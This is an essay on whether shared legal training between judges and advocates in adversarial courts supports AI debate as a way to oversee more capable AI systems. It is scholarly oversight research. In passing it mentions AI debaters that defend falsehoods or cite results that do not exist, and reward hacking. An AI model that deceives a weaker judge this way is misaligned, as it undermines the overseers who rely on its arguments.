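# Shared legal training in adversarial courts and what it implies for AI debate

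## How courts and AI debate rely on a judge

In adversarial adjudication, each side of a dispute presents its own case to a neutral judge or jury, who decides the outcome. Courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, India and other common-law countries work this way. AI debate is a method of supervising artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks the winner. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way to check answers that people cannot check unaided, and they named legal argument as a useful comparison.

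The comparison between courts and AI debate is appealing because a judge who did not witness the events can often decide sensibly between two lawyers who each present only one side. But the judge and both lawyers have studied law and read the same cases, and the judge may know the subject better than either lawyer. A person choosing between two AI systems far more capable than any person may have none of these advantages, in which case it is unclear how much of the courts' experience applies.

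### From complaint to appeal

In a US federal civil case, the plaintiff first files a complaint. According to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the complaint describes the harm, explains how the defendant caused it, shows that the court has jurisdiction and asks for a remedy. The defendant usually has 21 days to file an answer. Lawyers call the complaint and answer the pleadings. The defendant can also ask the judge to dismiss the case, for instance because the complaint makes no claim that the law recognises, and the judge can rule on that before any witness testifies.

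If the case continues, the sides exchange documents and the names of witnesses in a stage before trial called discovery. They also take depositions, in which witnesses answer the lawyers' questions under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, arguing that no dispute of fact needs a trial and that the law clearly favours its position. The sides argue this largely in writing, through a motion, a response and a reply. Before a trial, the judge and the parties also meet to work out which issues matter. According to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, the overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, by a judge's order or by settlement.

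At trial, the lawyers call witnesses, question each other's witnesses, object to improper questions and make closing arguments. The plaintiff has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The judge rules on objections but otherwise mostly stays out of the contest. The English judge Lord Denning wanted the advocates to "put the weights into the scales" and the judge to see at the end which way the balance tilts (quoted by Aamna Aslam in the Bolch Judicial Institute's *Pathways to Justice*, 2025).

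The loser can usually appeal. In the federal system, three judges hear the appeal on the trial record, with no new evidence or witnesses. The appellant files a brief arguing that the trial court made an error, and the other side files one defending the decision or arguing that the error made no difference. More than 80 percent of federal appeals are decided on the briefs alone, according to U.S. Courts. If there is oral argument, each side gets about 15 minutes, and judges may interrupt with questions. U.S. Courts' *Appeals* describes it as a structured discussion of the legal principles in dispute. The panel usually explains its decision in a written opinion that applies precedent, meaning earlier decisions in similar cases. So a good deal of the work in adversarial courts is trained lawyers writing to other trained lawyers.

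In the inquisitorial systems of France, Italy and much of Latin America, the judge leads the inquiry, gathers evidence and questions witnesses, while the lawyers mostly react. Few countries have a purely inquisitorial or purely adversarial system. French criminal procedure, for example, begins with an inquisitorial stage and later moves to adversarial cross-examination.

### Who decides law and who decides fact

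Courts distinguish questions of fact, which concern what happened, from questions of law, which concern what the legal rule is and requires. If a car hits a cyclist, whether the light was red is a question of fact, and whether the law demands more care of a driver at night is a question of law. In a jury trial, the jury finds the facts, and the judge determines the law and explains it to the jurors. When there is no jury, the judge decides both.

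Many disputes combine questions of fact and law. Whether a driver was negligent depends on what the driver did and on what the law means by reasonable care. In *Not Shaken, Not Stirred*, Newman (2026), a federal appeals judge, describes three ways to handle such mixed questions before a jury. The judge could tell the jurors how the law would apply to every set of facts they might find, which fails because nobody can foresee all the combinations. The judge could ask the jurors a long list of factual questions and then apply the law to their answers. Or the judge could state the law in fairly general terms and let the jurors apply it, which is in effect what the authorities Newman cites settle for. Jurors therefore apply legal concepts, but only in the broad form that fits into a judge's instructions.

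Appeal courts also treat law and fact differently. They decide questions of law afresh, without deferring to the trial judge, but generally overturn findings of fact only if they were "clearly erroneous". For mixed questions, which apply a legal standard to facts, the US Supreme Court held in a 2018 bankruptcy case that the standard of review depends on whether the work is primarily legal or primarily factual. In 2025 it repeated that appeal courts should usually defer when the tribunal below had to weigh evidence and judge credibility. Newman is not fully convinced, because applying a legal standard seems to him a legal task however many facts are involved. He suspects that courts review afresh where they want a clear rule, such as on when police may search, and defer where they can do without one, such as on whether a driver was careless.

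Whatever the right account of mixed questions, appellate practice assumes that any competent judge knows the law. Appellate judges can redo the legal analysis from the written record, but they cannot watch a witness hesitate. Shared legal training therefore primarily explains how courts handle law, and explaining how they handle facts requires a further argument.

### Two AI systems and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the basic game. Two AI systems see the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to some limit. A judge reads the exchange and picks the winner under an instruction such as "reward whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so one system's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can. The debates serve mainly to train the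 systems, and afterwards a system can give its answer without a debate.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument to a point the judge can settle, without listing every merit of every destination. If both argue well, that line is evidence about all the arguments they left out. It helps that the judge already knows what a passport is for and can work out whether two weeks is soon enough.

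Debate then depends on Irving and colleagues' explicit claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, the honest debater, who defends the correct answer truthfully, should beat the dishonest debater, who defends a wrong one, and training should favour honesty. They add that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. They also offer two analogies. In complexity theory, a limited judge can settle much harder problems with two debaters than alone. In the board game Go, a novice cannot tell whether a move by a champion-level program is good, but can watch two copies of the program play the game out and then count the score. The novice shares only the rules with the players, which is enough because the rules determine exactly who has won.

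*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026), a theoretical paper, counts debate among the primary approaches to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check for themselves. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might use debate training in arguing that a slightly superhuman research system is safe to run inside the company. Whether debate helps seems to depend a good deal on who is judging, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests.

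### What debate researchers have taken from the courts

The 2018 proposal, *AI safety via debate*, calls legal argument a useful analogy because domain experts in court explain details to judges or juries who have no knowledge of the domain. It also notes limits to the comparison. An advocate in court has to take the client's side, but the two AI systems choose what to argue for and may even give the same answer, so the rules require neither to defend a falsehood. An AI debater also needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas contestants in competitive debating lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered.

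The AI debate proposal looked to courts for cases in which the person deciding knows less than the person explaining. For example, when an engineer testifies about why a crane collapsed, the judge and the lawyers have legal training but don't know the engineering. The objection that judges and advocates have the same training concerns the judge's relation to the lawyers rather than to the expert, so both descriptions can be accurate.

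Drawing on legal critics, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) describe several faults of the adversary system in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The more skilful advocate may win with tricks, American prosecutors have more money and better access to forensic laboratories than the defence, and lawyers surprise each other with evidence they have kept secret. Trials can be so long and costly that defendants accept plea bargains against their own interest, and partisan handling of witnesses can distort the facts. They argue that AI debate can avoid some of these problems, because the same model can argue both sides, which removes differences in skill and access to information, and because long debates between machines are much cheaper than long trials.

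They also consider the inquisitorial alternative, in which a neutral AI magistrate investigates and reports, and find it circular. Such a magistrate would have to want the truth, and getting AI systems to aim at the truth is the problem that debate is supposed to solve. This is a fair objection to replacing debate with a magistrate, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't settle whether weighing two opposing versions of the facts leads to the truth in the limit.

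The forum post *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* focuses on the rules of evidence. Evidence law presumes that relevant evidence is admissible, then makes many exceptions, often because the people finding the facts are fallible. Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence when dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury substantially outweigh its value as proof. Other rules restrict using a person's character to prove what that person did, and using statements made out of court. The post suggests training AI debaters to avoid the kinds of argument that have proved troublesome, or having a mediator screen out those arguments before the judge sees them.

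Applying rules of evidence to AI debate raises two difficulties. First, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law* questioned why we should think the rules evolved towards truth rather than the legal system's other purposes. Second, to apply anything like Rule 403, someone has to estimate how much an argument proves and how badly it might mislead. In court, a trained judge does this for the jury, but a mediator who cannot follow the argument cannot make either estimate.

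Neither Michael and colleagues nor the forum post says much about what the judge and the advocates share before anyone speaks. The omission is slightly odd for Michael and colleagues, since the same pool of people served as both debaters and judges in their experiment. Debate researchers have written the shared background down in at least one place, a prompt for the judge of mathematical answers in an appendix to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). The prompt allows a solution to use definitions and well-known facts from a typical undergraduate mathematics degree without proof, but a solution that cites an advanced outside result without proving it counts as incorrect. The judge decides where the line falls and is warned that the debater may cite results that do not exist. This arrangement is similar to what courts do, but it assumes that the judge knows what an undergraduate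 mathematician knows.

### Four gaps between judge and debaters

Debaters can know more than the judge in several ways, and courts offer much more reassurance about some of these than others.

An information gap exists when the debaters have seen evidence that the judge has not seen but would understand. For example, a landlord and a tenant might ask a friend who has not read their lease to settle whether it allows dogs. The friend can answer once someone shows them the right clause.

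A skill gap exists when the debaters reason faster or better than the judge with concepts they all share. For example, two grandmasters disagree about whether White is winning, and a club player knows what every piece does and what checkmate is but cannot work out who is right.

In a vocabulary gap, the judge doesn't know a word the debaters use but can learn it from a short definition. For example, a plumber might blame a bad smell on a dry trap. Once the customer is told that the trap is the bend in the pipe under the sink, where standing water keeps sewer gas out, they can go and look.

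A concept gap is a worse problem, in which no explanation short enough for the proceeding lets the judge tell when the debaters' concept applies. For example, two radiologists might disagree about whether a shadow on a scan looks malignant. The patient knows what "malignant" means but can't tell which shadows look malignant, and learning to do so takes years of seeing scans. The definition has to mention the length of the proceeding because the gap would close if the patient had those years.

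The information gap has been by far the easiest for researchers to create in experiments. AI systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so the original proposal recommended hiding a source from the judge, which let debaters know more than the judge without having to reason better. Michael and colleagues did the same with short stories that only the debaters could read, and acknowledged that this is a limited notion of an expertise gap. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), by contrast, the judge sees both the problem and the proposed answer, and the answer comes from a stronger model, which is closer to a skill gap. Irving and colleagues themselves worried about a gap in concepts, because they expected sophisticated arguments to depend on concepts that the judge cannot understand. They thought this would be manageable where the judge can check a mechanical procedure,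 but hard where people reason with concepts that nobody has formalised.

### The argument from shared training

With these distinctions in place, the case against leaning on the courts has four steps:

1. Courts decide acceptably partly because judge and advocates share doctrine, vocabulary and norms of argument.
2. On questions of law, the judge can often check the advocates independently.
3. With debaters far more capable than the judge, neither condition would hold.
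4. So the record of courts gives little support for AI debate in that case.

The word "acceptably" in step 1 is deliberately modest, because there is no independent record of correct verdicts against which to measure how often courts are right, and because courts don't aim only at the truth. In its comparison of criminal procedure, the Federal Judicial Center's *Legal Traditions* describes adversarial rules as focused on procedural fairness and inquisitorial rules as intended to find the truth. Someone who thinks adversarial courts are bad at finding the truth will reject step 1, but is also unlikely to cite courts in support of AI debate.

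Following an argument and checking it are easy to confuse. A judge who shares the advocates' vocabulary can follow their arguments, but checking them takes more. If an advocate cites a precedent, for example, the judge can read the case and see whether the advocate has described it accurately. A new judge hearing two veteran tax lawyers may be able to follow their arguments but struggle to check them.

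This matters for step 3, which is probably the least secure of the four. A more capable AI system does not necessarily use concepts foreign to the judge. AI systems that learned from human writing start out with human words, and a very capable debater could keep to ordinary language and reason better than the judge. That skill gap would make independent checking much harder but leave most of the shared vocabulary intact. The debaters and judge would lose their shared background as well only if the arguments depended on concepts that the judge could not learn in the time available. Whether strong AI systems will argue like that, and whether a judge needs to understand such concepts to choose correctly, are open questions.

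Step 4 is about what the analogy with courts supports, and it does not imply that debate fails. If the courts' record does not transfer to AI debate, supporters of debate lose one reason for confidence but keep any reasons that come from theory and from experiments with actual debaters and judges. This weakens the case for debate much less than an unfavourable comparison would.

How much is lost depends on what "partly because" means in step 1. People who call shared training a precondition of good adjudication could mean that it is necessary, so that courts without it would decide badly. A common language is presumably necessary in this way, since a judge who understood neither advocate could only guess. They could instead mean that shared training improves decisions but that something else can substitute for it, as a clear explanation can sometimes stand in for knowledge the judge lacks.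 Or shared training might merely accompany good adjudication without contributing to it, like the tradition of wearing wigs that English judges and barristers also share.

If shared training is necessary for good decisions, the conclusion in step 4 is if anything too mild, because courts would then be evidence against debate between far superior systems, at least to the extent that such a debate resembles a trial. If shared training only contributes to good decisions, step 4 is about right, with a discount that depends on how much the training contributes and how good the substitutes are. If it merely accompanies good decisions, step 4 does not follow. Studying courts that manage without the shared training might settle which of these is true, but introspection by judges will not. Lay juries are the obvious place to start, although a jury decides the facts while a trained judge decides the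 law.

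## What judges and advocates share

A lawyer who cites a case to a judge doesn't explain what a precedent is or why another court's decision matters. Both already know, and each relies on the other knowing. People who study conversation call this shared background common ground. The argument from shared training depends on what common ground judges and advocates have and how much it affects their decisions.

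### Common ground

In *Common Ground* (2002), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker calls a claim common ground if everyone in a conversation accepts it for the purposes of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Accepting a claim doesn't require believing it. For instance, when a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge and both sides generally treat the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, although the defendant may dispute all of them later.

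A fact is common ground only if each person also knows that the others know it. Suppose the judge and the plaintiff's lawyer both drive through the junction where an accident happened, but neither knows that the other does. The junction's layout is not yet common ground, so the lawyer will sensibly explain it from scratch.

Speakers presuppose what they take to be common ground. A lawyer who asks when a company stopped underpaying its drivers presupposes that it once underpaid them. A listener who has heard nothing about underpayment can object, but people often just accept the presupposition, which philosophers of language call accommodation. If a stranger mentions picking up her sister at the airport, people accept that she has a sister. Accommodation does no harm there, but a judge who doesn't know the background to an argument may accept a false assumption without noticing that anyone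 has made a claim.

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan describe how people add to their common ground in *Grounding in Communication* (1991). One person says something, and the other gives some evidence of understanding it, perhaps by nodding, answering sensibly or repeating a phone number back. They continue until both think the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. How easy this is depends on the medium. Someone speaking face to face can see a frown and rephrase. A letter writer can't do this, but can revise the letter before sending it, and the reader can reread it.

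In oral argument, as in a conversation, lawyers can often tell whether the judges are following them. But federal appeals courts decide most appeals on the briefs alone, so lawyers usually get no sign until the decision arrives, much like someone who has sent a letter. They can still make themselves understood because they can predict fairly well what a judge will understand without help.

People with common ground can still disagree about who should win, hold different values and differ in ability. Two opposing lawyers can agree completely on what an earlier case decided and disagree about whether it helps the tenant or the landlord. A judge who abhors the death penalty and one who supports it have read the same cases on it. A trainee may have learned the same law as the best advocate in the country and still lose nearly every argument against them.

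### The parts of legal training

Lawyers spend much of their training learning doctrine, the rules and principles that courts have drawn from statutes and earlier decisions. They also learn how legal authorities rank. A federal trial judge in Boston must follow the US Supreme Court and the federal appeals court for that region, but may disregard a decision of the appeals court in Chicago if its reasoning seems poor. If an advocate in Boston cites only decisions from Chicago, the judge and the opposing lawyer will both notice the weakness at once.

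Terms of art are words with a special legal meaning. In American libel law, a public official has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It has nothing to do with ill will. One sentence is enough to explain this to someone who doesn't know it, but because "malice" is an ordinary English word, they may not realise they need an explanation.

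Lawyers also recognise certain moves in argument, such as following a precedent (applying its rule to the new case) and distinguishing it (pointing out a difference that makes the rule inapplicable). They have accepted ways of interpreting statutes too. If a sign bans "dogs, cats and other animals" from a café, lawyers tend to read the general words at the end as covering only things of the same kind as those before them, so the ban might not cover a snail.

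Judges and advocates seem to share a fairly small range of arguments. Larson (2021), in *Precedent as Rational Persuasion*, examined 5,638 uses of cited cases in 199 American briefs and judicial opinions. All but 383 (6.8 percent) supported a rule, supported a policy argument, generalised about earlier cases or gave an example of how to apply a rule or standard. Rule statements were about twice as common as analogies with earlier cases and four times as common as policy arguments. Judges used cases more often to support rules and less often as examples than advocates did, but both used the same kinds of argument. Larson adds that an argument isn't good merely because lawyers commonly make it.

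Judges and advocates also both know the duties of candour. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states broadly follow, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of law to a court. The lawyer must also disclose any case from the controlling jurisdiction that they know to be directly against their client, if the other side has missed it. When an advocate discloses no such case, the judge therefore has some reassurance that the advocate doesn't know of one. The judge has much less reassurance about the facts, because lawyers in an ordinary contested case have no general duty to volunteer facts that hurt their client.

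Finally, lawyers acquire a sense of which arguments are plausible, often before they can say why. The American law professor Karl Llewellyn called this situation sense. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) compares it with pattern recognition in other skilled work. Strong chess players recognise that a position resembles others they have seen, and mostly don't look further ahead than weaker players. A doctor needs a reasonable guess about the disease before knowing which tests to order. If a tenant claims that the landlord agreed to renew the lease by not answering an email, an experienced judge will probably suspect that the claim fails and then look for the reason. In Llewellyn's view, formal legal arguments work partly by getting another lawyer to see the case as one of a familiar type. This requires the other lawyer to have learned the types.

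### One argument about a precedent

One of the problems that Kahan and colleagues gave to judges shows how these parts combine. A statute makes it a crime for an official to "knowingly violate" a ban on disclosing confidential information from an investigation. A police officer warned a family planning centre about someone who had applied to work there under false pretences. He knew that the information was confidential, but says he didn't know that any law prohibited him from disclosing it. The trial judge refused to tell the jury that this would be a defence, and the officer has appealed. Suppose that the statute is federal, and that his lawyer makes the following argument:

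> The statute punishes only an official who "knowingly" violates it. In *Liparota v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the government must prove that the defendant knew his possession of food stamps was unauthorised. The officer did not know that the law prohibited his disclosure, so this court must acquit him.

The argument sounds complete, and its description of the 1985 *Liparota* decision is accurate. To tell whether it is any good, a judge has to know quite a lot that the lawyer has not said:

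1. The Supreme Court's reading of a federal statute binds every other court. If the statute were a state law, the state's own courts could treat *Liparota* as advice.
2. "Held" refers to what the court had to decide in order to resolve the case. A passing remark would carry less weight.
3. *Liparota* interpreted a statute about food stamps, so it doesn't automatically settle what "knowingly" means in a statute about police files.
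4. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence. *Liparota* is a departure from that rule, and the lawyer needs to show that the reasons for departing from it apply here too.
5. "Knowingly" may apply to some parts of an offence and not to others. The officer knew that he was disclosing something and that it was confidential.
6. In *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971), about a company that shipped acid without the proper description on its papers, the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" covered the company's conduct but not the existence of the regulation. The statute in that case used the words "knowingly violates", which are closer to the officer's statute than the food stamp law is.
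7. *Liparota* left the 1971 decision standing and distinguished it. People who ship dangerous chemicals should expect regulation, whereas the government's reading of the food stamp law could have made criminals of people doing apparently innocent things.
8. When a criminal statute remains ambiguous after all this, courts lean towards the defendant. This helps the officer.
9. The appeal is about what the trial judge told the jury. If the officer's lawyer is right about the law, the usual remedy is a new trial, because what he actually knew is a question of fact. The court would not simply acquit him.

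The argument is probably bad, mainly because of what the lawyer leaves out. A judge who knew only what the three sentences contain would have no reason to reject the argument. If the lawyer knows about *International Minerals*, leaving it out may also breach the duty of candour, unless the prosecutor cites it. The judge might find the case anyway in a few minutes of research.

A competent prosecutor could explain all nine points in a page or two, and an intelligent person with no legal training could follow the explanation. So for most of what the judge needs here, the only gap would be one of information or vocabulary. But the judge would still have to decide whether an officer leaking a confidential file is more like a company shipping acid or more like Liparota, a sandwich shop owner who bought food stamps, and none of the nine points settles that. A lawyer would compare the case with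 many others in which courts had asked whether a defendant should have expected a rule.

### Rules or practice

Legal theorists disagree about what guides a judge in making such a comparison. Owen Fiss argued in *Objectivity and Interpretation* (1982) that disciplining rules limit how judges may read a legal text. These rules determine which sources count and how much weight each deserves, and other people can use them as a standard for saying that a judge is wrong. They have authority because a community of judges and lawyers recognises them. Fiss called this an interpretive community, a phrase he borrowed from the literary critic Stanley Fish. In his view, judges belong to it because of their office and cannot leave it while still claiming to speak for the law.

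Fish replied in *Fish v. Fiss* (1984) that rules cannot constrain a reader by themselves, because a rule is another text that someone has to interpret. He imagined a basketball coach who tells a novice to take only good shots, and explains that a good shot is an open one from near the basket. With the team down by a point in the last seconds of a game, the novice follows the rule and turns down a closely guarded shot. The coach could add an exception for the last few seconds, but would then need exceptions to that exception. Only experienced players know how to apply the rule, and they don't need it.

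Fish thought that training shapes what lawyers see in a text before they consult any rule, an idea close to Llewellyn's situation sense. In his view, lawyers still can't make a text mean anything they like, because their practice constrains how they read it. If Fish is right, a handbook will help an untrained judge least where the judge most needs help.

I would not push this too far, and the officer's case suggests why.

 

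A beginner who has read the ninth point can see, without any feel for the law, that the lawyer's request for an acquittal fails. Rules about which court binds which are also easy to apply in most cases. Fish's objection is much stronger for the comparison between the leaked file and the acid, where a handbook could only tell judges to consider whether the officer should have expected a rule.

### Llewellyn's steadying factors

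Training may not be the only reason that courts behave consistently. In *The Common Law Tradition* (1960), Llewellyn tried to explain why lawyers could predict the decisions of American appeal courts as well as they did. He listed fourteen "steadying factors" that make decisions more predictable. In the 1930s he had been a leading legal realist, one of the scholars who doubted that written rules determine what courts do, but by 1960 he was more worried that lawyers had lost confidence in the courts. *Karl N. Llewellyn, American Legal Realism, and the Steadying Factors* (Covell, 2000) interprets the book as a substantial retreat from Llewellyn's earlier position.

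The table below sorts the factors by whether they depend mainly on what judges and lawyers have learned or on how the court organises its work. Llewellyn did not divide them this way, and a few could fit in more than one group.

| Factor | How it steadies decisions | Mainly |
|---|---|---|
| Law-conditioned officials | Judges have legal education and experience | Training |
| Legal doctrine | Existing rules and concepts set the context | Training |
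| Known doctrinal techniques | Judges apply doctrine in accepted ways | Training |
| Responsibility for justice | Judges seek a just result even when doctrine pulls the other way | Both |
| One right answer | Judges assume that each case has a single right answer | Training |
| Published opinion | The court gives reasons that will also apply to similar cases | Institution |
| Frozen record | The court considers only the record from below | Institution |
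| Issues fixed in advance | The parties narrow and phrase the questions beforehand | Institution |
| Adversary argument | Trained lawyers point out issues, authorities and consequences | Both |
| Group decision | Several judges are less prone to extremes than one | Institution |
| Judicial security and honesty | Judges have protection from people who dislike their rulings | Institution |
| Known bench | Lawyers can learn how particular judges approach cases | Both |
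| Period style | Courts of the same era share a way of working | Training |
| Professional judicial office | The office puts pressure on judges to be impartial | Institution |

Llewellyn gave most attention to period style. In what he called the Grand Style, judges respect precedents but test them against the reputation of the judge who wrote them, against broader principles and against their likely consequences. In the Formal Style, judges present the rules as deciding the case and leave policy to the legislature. Llewellyn thought the Grand Style was more predictable, because judges who think very differently can apply a rule the same way if it makes sense.

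Doctrine puts pressure only on judges who regard it as binding. Cotter's *The Steadying Effect of Law-Conditioned Officials* identifies this weakness in doctrine as a steadying factor as an obstacle to legal certainty. Llewellyn's answer was that judges' education and professional background have taught them to accept the limits doctrine sets. Without this training, the same doctrine might have little influence on their decisions.

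The institutional factors are much easier to reproduce in a new setting. Someone designing an AI debate can fix the evidence in advance, narrow the question, use several judges and require written reasons. None of these requires the judge to know what the debaters know. If these arrangements account for most of the steadiness of appeal courts, then a gap in training between judge and debaters matters less than the argument from shared training implies. But Llewellyn's list doesn't show how much each factor contributes. The law professor Julius Cohen noted in his review, *Llewellyn's Lea-Ways*, that Llewellyn relied on the kind of prediction a merchant or stockbroker makes from experience and offered no statistical measure.

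### Testing whether training changes decisions

Kahan and colleagues measured the effect of one part of the list, legal training, on one kind of error. They wanted to know whether people interpret a statute to suit their political and cultural outlook, and whether judges and lawyers do so less than others. They recruited 253 sitting state judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the US public. (The article also gives 225 lawyers and 250 students in its description of the sample, but only the first pair of figures matches its stated total of 1,554.)

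Each participant imagined being a judge and decided two cases. In the case of the police officer, half of the participants read that the family planning centre he tipped off gave information about abortion, and the other half read that it was religious and counselled women on alternatives to abortion. In the other case, the defendants had left 400 reusable water containers in a desert wildlife preserve near the Mexican border, and participants decided whether this counted as depositing "junk" or "other debris". Some read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, and others read that they were construction workers building a fence to keep those people out.

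In the researchers' professional judgement, these changes made no difference to the legal question. So if people with opposite outlooks changed their answers in opposite directions, their sympathies were probably influencing how they interpreted the statute. The researchers measured outlook with four questions about equality, authority and the role of government, which participants answered after the cases.

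Members of the public did change their answers. Among those with a hierarchical and individualistic outlook, 77 percent found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41 percent found that the construction workers had. Among those with an egalitarian and communitarian outlook, the figures were 52 and 74 percent. The researchers then estimated, across both cases, how much more likely each group was to find a violation when that result suited their outlook:

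| Group | Estimated effect of outlook, in percentage points | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 22 | ±6 |
| Law students | 12 | ±14 |
| Lawyers | 2 | ±14 |
| Judges | −5 | ±12 |

The judges' figure is slightly negative, meaning their answers leaned a little against their outlook, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data were about 20 times more consistent with no effect on judges than with a 10-point effect, but less than three times more consistent with no effect than with a 5-point effect, so a small bias remains possible. For lawyers, the data were equally consistent with no effect and a 5-point effect.

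Judges and lawyers also agreed with one another much more than members of the public did. In both versions of each case, clear majorities of them decided that the officer had broken the law and that the aid workers who left water containers had not. The public split almost evenly in three of the four versions, and 65 percent found against the aid workers in the other. The statutes were ambiguous, and grammar and dictionaries did not settle either case. Perhaps the lawyers were using something like the rule that a general word at the end of a list covers only things similar to the listed items, since a refillable container looks rather unlike garbage.

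When asked about the risks of climate change and legal marijuana, the judges and lawyers divided along the same political lines as everyone else, so they were not simply less political people. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from this bias, but only while they are doing legal reasoning. General cleverness does not explain the result well, since earlier studies had found that people who reason more carefully are often more polarised on such topics. Long practice at being neutral does not seem to be the main cause either, because the lawyers did roughly as well as the judges.

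The researchers could not randomly assign people to law school, however, so those who became lawyers may have differed from the public before their training. The students should help separate these explanations, because they had also chosen law but had less training. Their estimated effect is about halfway between the public's and the lawyers', as we would expect if training is responsible. But the margin of error is wide enough to include both no effect and an effect as large as the public's.

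Political values also had no legitimate role in the cases. In an earlier study by Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci, judges' political outlooks did not predict whether they would admit social science evidence about deterrence, but did predict whether they would treat it as decisive on whether the death penalty is constitutional. Kahan and colleagues reply that the constitutional question calls for a moral judgement, so a difference in values there need not be a bias. This is reasonable, but it also means that training produces less agreement on the questions people care about most.

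The experiment supports the claim that training improves decisions, at least by removing one source of bad ones. It doesn't test what the judge gains from having the same training as the advocates, because the participants read a summary of each case instead of hearing two lawyers argue it.

### Agreement and correctness

Agreement among most judges doesn't prove that their answer is right. In law, agreement is easily mistaken for correctness because often the only way to check an answer is to ask other competent lawyers. Llewellyn faced this problem when he tried to show that appeal courts generally reach sensible results. According to Cohen, he described decisions he found sensible and expected qualified readers to see the sense in them. Cohen compares this to locating pain by asking several patients where it hurts, which works better the more their reports agree. But Llewellyn counted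 only the reports of people with enough feel for the law, and his only test of who had it was whether they could see the sense in such decisions.

Cohen also pointed out that Llewellyn's readers knew how the cases had ended. He would have preferred to ask lawyers beforehand, and wondered how many would have predicted *Palsgraf*, a 1928 New York case about how far a railway's liability for carelessness extends. Asking beforehand would be a fairer test of whether lawyers can predict decisions, but it would not show that the decisions were good, since a lawyer who knows a court's bad habits can predict its bad decisions too.

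An experiment by Andrew Wistrich, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Chris Guthrie shows how hard it can be to distinguish a shared bias from shared legal sense. They asked judges whether a defendant's affidavit met the requirements of a medical marijuana law. The judges were more likely to accept the affidavit of a married accountant with no criminal record than that of an unemployed 19-year-old on probation for beating his ex-girlfriend. Judges of different political views reacted in much the same way. The experimenters thought the judges' feelings about the two men had influenced their decisions. Kahan and colleagues noticed a legal difference that could also explain the result. The law required a serious or debilitating condition, and the accountant's affidavit described severe pain from bone cancer, while the young man's described occasional mild seizures that were not debilitating. The judges would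 agree under either explanation, so their agreement isn't evidence for either one.

Training can also move many judges in the same direction at once. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, 2022) studies an intensive economics course that almost half of US federal judges attended between 1976 and 1999. The course was popular with judges from all backgrounds and admitted them on a first-come, first-served basis, which makes it less likely that only judges who already favoured its ideas signed up. The paper compares the same judges' decisions before and after they attended. Afterwards, the judges used more economic language, reached more conservative results in economic cases, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer criminal sentences.

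This doesn't show that the course taught the judges something false. They may have been too ready to side with regulators before, and the economics may have corrected them. But where the law had one right answer and had not changed, the judges cannot have been right both before and after the course. The shared instruction must therefore have either added errors or removed them, and we could not tell which just from seeing that the judges now reasoned more alike.

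An adversarial hearing is poorly suited to catching an error that the judge and both advocates share. Advocates have limited time, so they argue the points on which they think they might persuade the judge, and these rarely include an assumption that all three learned in the same classroom. Two copies of one AI model may likewise share a mistake that neither has reason to raise. A judge without the same training might question a shared assumption, but would also question many sound ones, and the advocates would have to spend time explaining each.

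## Judges as experts on the law

The second step of the argument from shared training is that judges can often check the advocates' legal claims themselves, because they know the law or can look it up.

The Latin maxim for this idea is *iura novit curia*, "the court knows the law". Germany and several other European countries follow its strongest form, in which the parties only need to establish the facts, and the court has to find and apply the right law even if neither party mentions it. Common-law courts depend much more on the advocates' legal arguments, but they don't treat the advocates as the source of the law, so the repeal of a statute still counts even if both lawyers overlook it.

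The maxim covers only the law that judges are supposed to have learned. English courts traditionally treat foreign law as a question of fact. A party who relies on Brazilian contract law in London usually has to prove what that law is, often by calling a Brazilian lawyer as an expert witness. So the judge's special position seems to come from having learned the law in question, not just from being a judge.

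### Checking and choosing

Suppose a tenant's lawyer claims that an earlier case lets tenants withhold rent when the heating fails, while the landlord's lawyer claims that it only lets them sue for the cost of repairs. The judge could accept the more convincing account, or could read the case and perhaps discover that it concerned a warehouse and has nothing to do with heating. Reading the case lets the judge reject both accounts instead of having to choose one. It also works when both lawyers are dishonest, or when the honest one explains things badly.

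A judge may reach the right answer just by choosing between the lawyers' accounts of a case, without opening it, if the landlord's lawyer reads out the sentence that refutes the tenant's account. AI debate relies heavily on this kind of choice. But in court the lawyers also know that the judge might open the case, which gives them a reason to describe it accurately even on the many occasions when nobody checks.

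A judge who reads every case a lawyer cites still won't see the ones the lawyer left out. The duty of candour partly fills this gap, but it only requires lawyers to disclose controlling decisions directly against their client. Lawyers have some reason to comply, because the judge may find the missing case anyway and the lawyer will then look ignorant or dishonest. A duty to volunteer harmful facts would be much harder to enforce, since often only the client knows them.

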